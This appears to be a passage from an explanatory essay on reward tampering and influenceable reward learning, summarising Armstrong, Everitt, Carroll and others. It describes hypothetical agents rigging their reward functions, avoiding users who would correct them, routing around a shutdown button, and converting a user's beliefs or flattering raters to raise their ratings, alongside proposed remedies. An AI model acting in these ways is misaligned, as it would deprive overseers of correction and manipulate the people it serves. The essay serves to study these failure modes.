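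The learner used ordinary Q-learning and was trained 1,000 times in each setting. It could exploit the learning process because its observations included its current belief about the reward function and it valued rewards several steps ahead. A learner that counted only the immediate reward would have had no reason to cross the grid to ask the mother. The experiment shows that simple algorithms can find policies that exploit the learning process, although the environment was built to reward them.

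### What the criterion implies for a count

Applying the criterion to training statistics is an inference from the definitions, not a result that Armstrong and colleagues prove. If the reward depends on a count of the agent's own choices, the process cannot be uninfluenceable, because those choices are not a fact about the environment. In the A/B example, an agent that always chooses A ends with lower rewards for both actions than one that always chooses B. The average reward function therefore depends on the policy, so the process is also riggable.

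This classification also depends on how the designer describes the reward. We could treat the whole formula, including the count, as a single function of the complete history. That function never changes, so there is nothing to rig, but the agent has the same incentives as before. Armstrong and colleagues observe that we can't tell from the agent's overall reward whether the learning process behind it is riggable. For a training statistic, it is more useful to ask whether the agent has the influence that the designer wants it to have.

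Some statistics estimate a fact that the agent should discover but not change. For example, a majority vote estimates the correct answer to a question, so a designer would want it to be uninfluenceable. A model that makes every vote agree on "1" changes this estimate but not the correct answer.

Other statistics measure the behaviour that the designer wants to change, and an uninfluenceable version would be useless. If DReST took its counts from a frozen copy of the agent that always chose long runs, short runs would earn more reward however often the agent chose them, so the agent would learn to choose them every time. A success rate that sets task difficulty is a mixed case, because the designer wants the agent to raise it by learning but not to lower it by failing on purpose.

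### Judging plans by the present reward function

One remedy allows the reward function to change but removes the agent's incentive to change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid where the designer wants an agent to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. By mistake, the reward program initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the program, but the agent can also flip either reward by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises the rewards it will later receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

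The remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its present reward function. That function rewards rocks but penalises diamonds, so a future in which both are rewarded is worth no more to the agent than the rocks in it.

How the agent treats corrections depends on what it assumes about its own later actions. If it foresees that a new reward function would change those actions, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always follow the current function, it has no reason to protect or change it. It neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning agents may naturally plan the second way.

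An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them, so it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to remove them to make room for diamonds. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

Applying this remedy to a training statistic deliberately makes the agent myopic. The agent in the A/B example then chooses A every time. It never games the statistic, but it also ignores any real downside the statistic was meant to represent.

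### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Another remedy keeps the agent far-sighted but adds a correction to its reward that cancels whatever it would gain by changing its reward function. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) illustrate this in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Half the visitors are old enough, and two thirds look old enough. A human checks one visitor in a hundred and corrects any mistake, and the robot loses 1 point of reward for each correction. Later, at the bar, the robot gets 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband.

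The robot earns about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, because the extra drinks add far more than the rare penalties take away.

The program corrects the robot's reward when the robot moves from the door to the bar. It adds the reward the robot could have expected under the door's reward function and subtracts the reward the robot now expects at the bar. Handing out more wristbands raises the bar reward and the deduction equally, so only the penalties matter at the door. The penalties average 1/200 per visitor if everyone gets a wristband and 1/300 if only people who look old enough do, so the robot goes back to judging by appearance. At the bar, the correction is already fixed, and the robot serves drinks as intended. The final deduction that cancels an exploration bonus works similarly.

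The same idea works in the A/B example. Each choice of A lowers later rewards by a total of 2, so the designer could add a bonus of 2 for every A. The average reward then becomes 2 + x instead of 2 − x, where x is the probability of choosing A, and a far-sighted learner chooses A just as a myopic one does. But the bonus has to match the real effect on later rewards. If the designer added only 0.5, the average would be 2 − 0.5x, and the far-sighted learner would still prefer B.

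The correction is harder to get right when the agent can avoid the event that triggers it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a shutdown button and a simple rule that, on shutdown, gives the agent the reward it would expect once it has reached the button. This rule doesn't compensate the agent for the reward it could have received by staying away, so the agent may still go around the button. The paper suggests basing the compensation on the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

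Armstrong and O'Rourke also acknowledge that their correction is not stable. The agent has no reason to keep the correction, because deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction but leaves it not quite indifferent.

### Learning from data the agent does not control

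The designer can also make the learning uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope that contains a reward function. If the agent must follow what someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect its goal. The stored votes that Shafayat and colleagues used as labels work the same way. If the agent must follow what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. But if it must follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, tampering doesn't help, because the agent can't learn what that message would have been by writing its own.

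The counterfactual version is more flexible, but the agent must predict what people would have told it under some default policy, and the designer must choose that policy well. On the grid, the counterfactual agent did well partly because its default policy was to ask the mother, whose answer counted as correct. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it under the default policy.

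A more direct approach treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. The designer must then specify how feedback relates to what people want, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relationship from experience. If the designer's assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Both approaches also leave the agent with an incentive to seek information, which could lead it to force the user to answer questions.

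Random checks provide independent data with less effort. In another version of the concert example, drinks affect the robot's reward only if a human has checked the visitor's age. The robot earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor. It can't affect which visitors the human checks or how old those visitors are, so it has no reason to give out extra wristbands. But only about one visitor in a hundred counts towards this reward, so an agent that had to learn from it would learn slowly.

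All these methods restrict how people can correct the agent later. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designer must decide much in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent.

### When the system can change what people want

Even if nobody tampers with the learning process, the preferences it measures may change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose state of mind, θ, determines how they evaluate each event. The system's actions can change θ. A change counts as the system's influence if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

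In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings total +100 over three steps, so a system that adds them up as he gives them does best by converting him. Krueger's news recommender can also raise its score by changing its audience.

A system that judged everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent his conversion. But if Bob were a believer at the start, it would keep him one and convert him back if he changed his mind. Initial preferences can even give the system a reason to change a person's mind. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial wish encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although he now rates every step at −10.

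Shortening the system's planning horizon is not a reliable solution either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly simple conditions, a system that maximises ratings over a long enough period will change a person's preferences if the new ones bring higher average ratings. A system with a one-step horizon would have no reason to convert Bob, but it may choose clickbait, which pleases users now and reduces their trust later. A longer horizon would let the system account for that loss of trust.

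They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count.

| Preferences used to judge the outcome | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Favours any change that ends in approval |
| Those the person started with | Can lock people in or push them towards a life they come to hate |
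| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
| Those of each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave inaction as the only option |
| Those of the present moment, with no planning ahead | Still permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose it |
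| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human ratings is close to the second rule, because people judge an answer after reading it. Such training would reward a model for flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

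The examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the system knows how people's preferences change and that doing nothing is a well-defined option. The second assumption is doubtful for a recommender that has to show something.

Bob's numbers are not enough to determine whether the influence is bad. Many people would welcome the same change if the numbers described a student who hates a subject at first and comes to love it. The payments in the A/B example are ambiguous in the same way, but there the designer knows why the formula includes the statistic. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree about what the system should do, and the designer cannot work out which of them to follow from how the system computes its reward.
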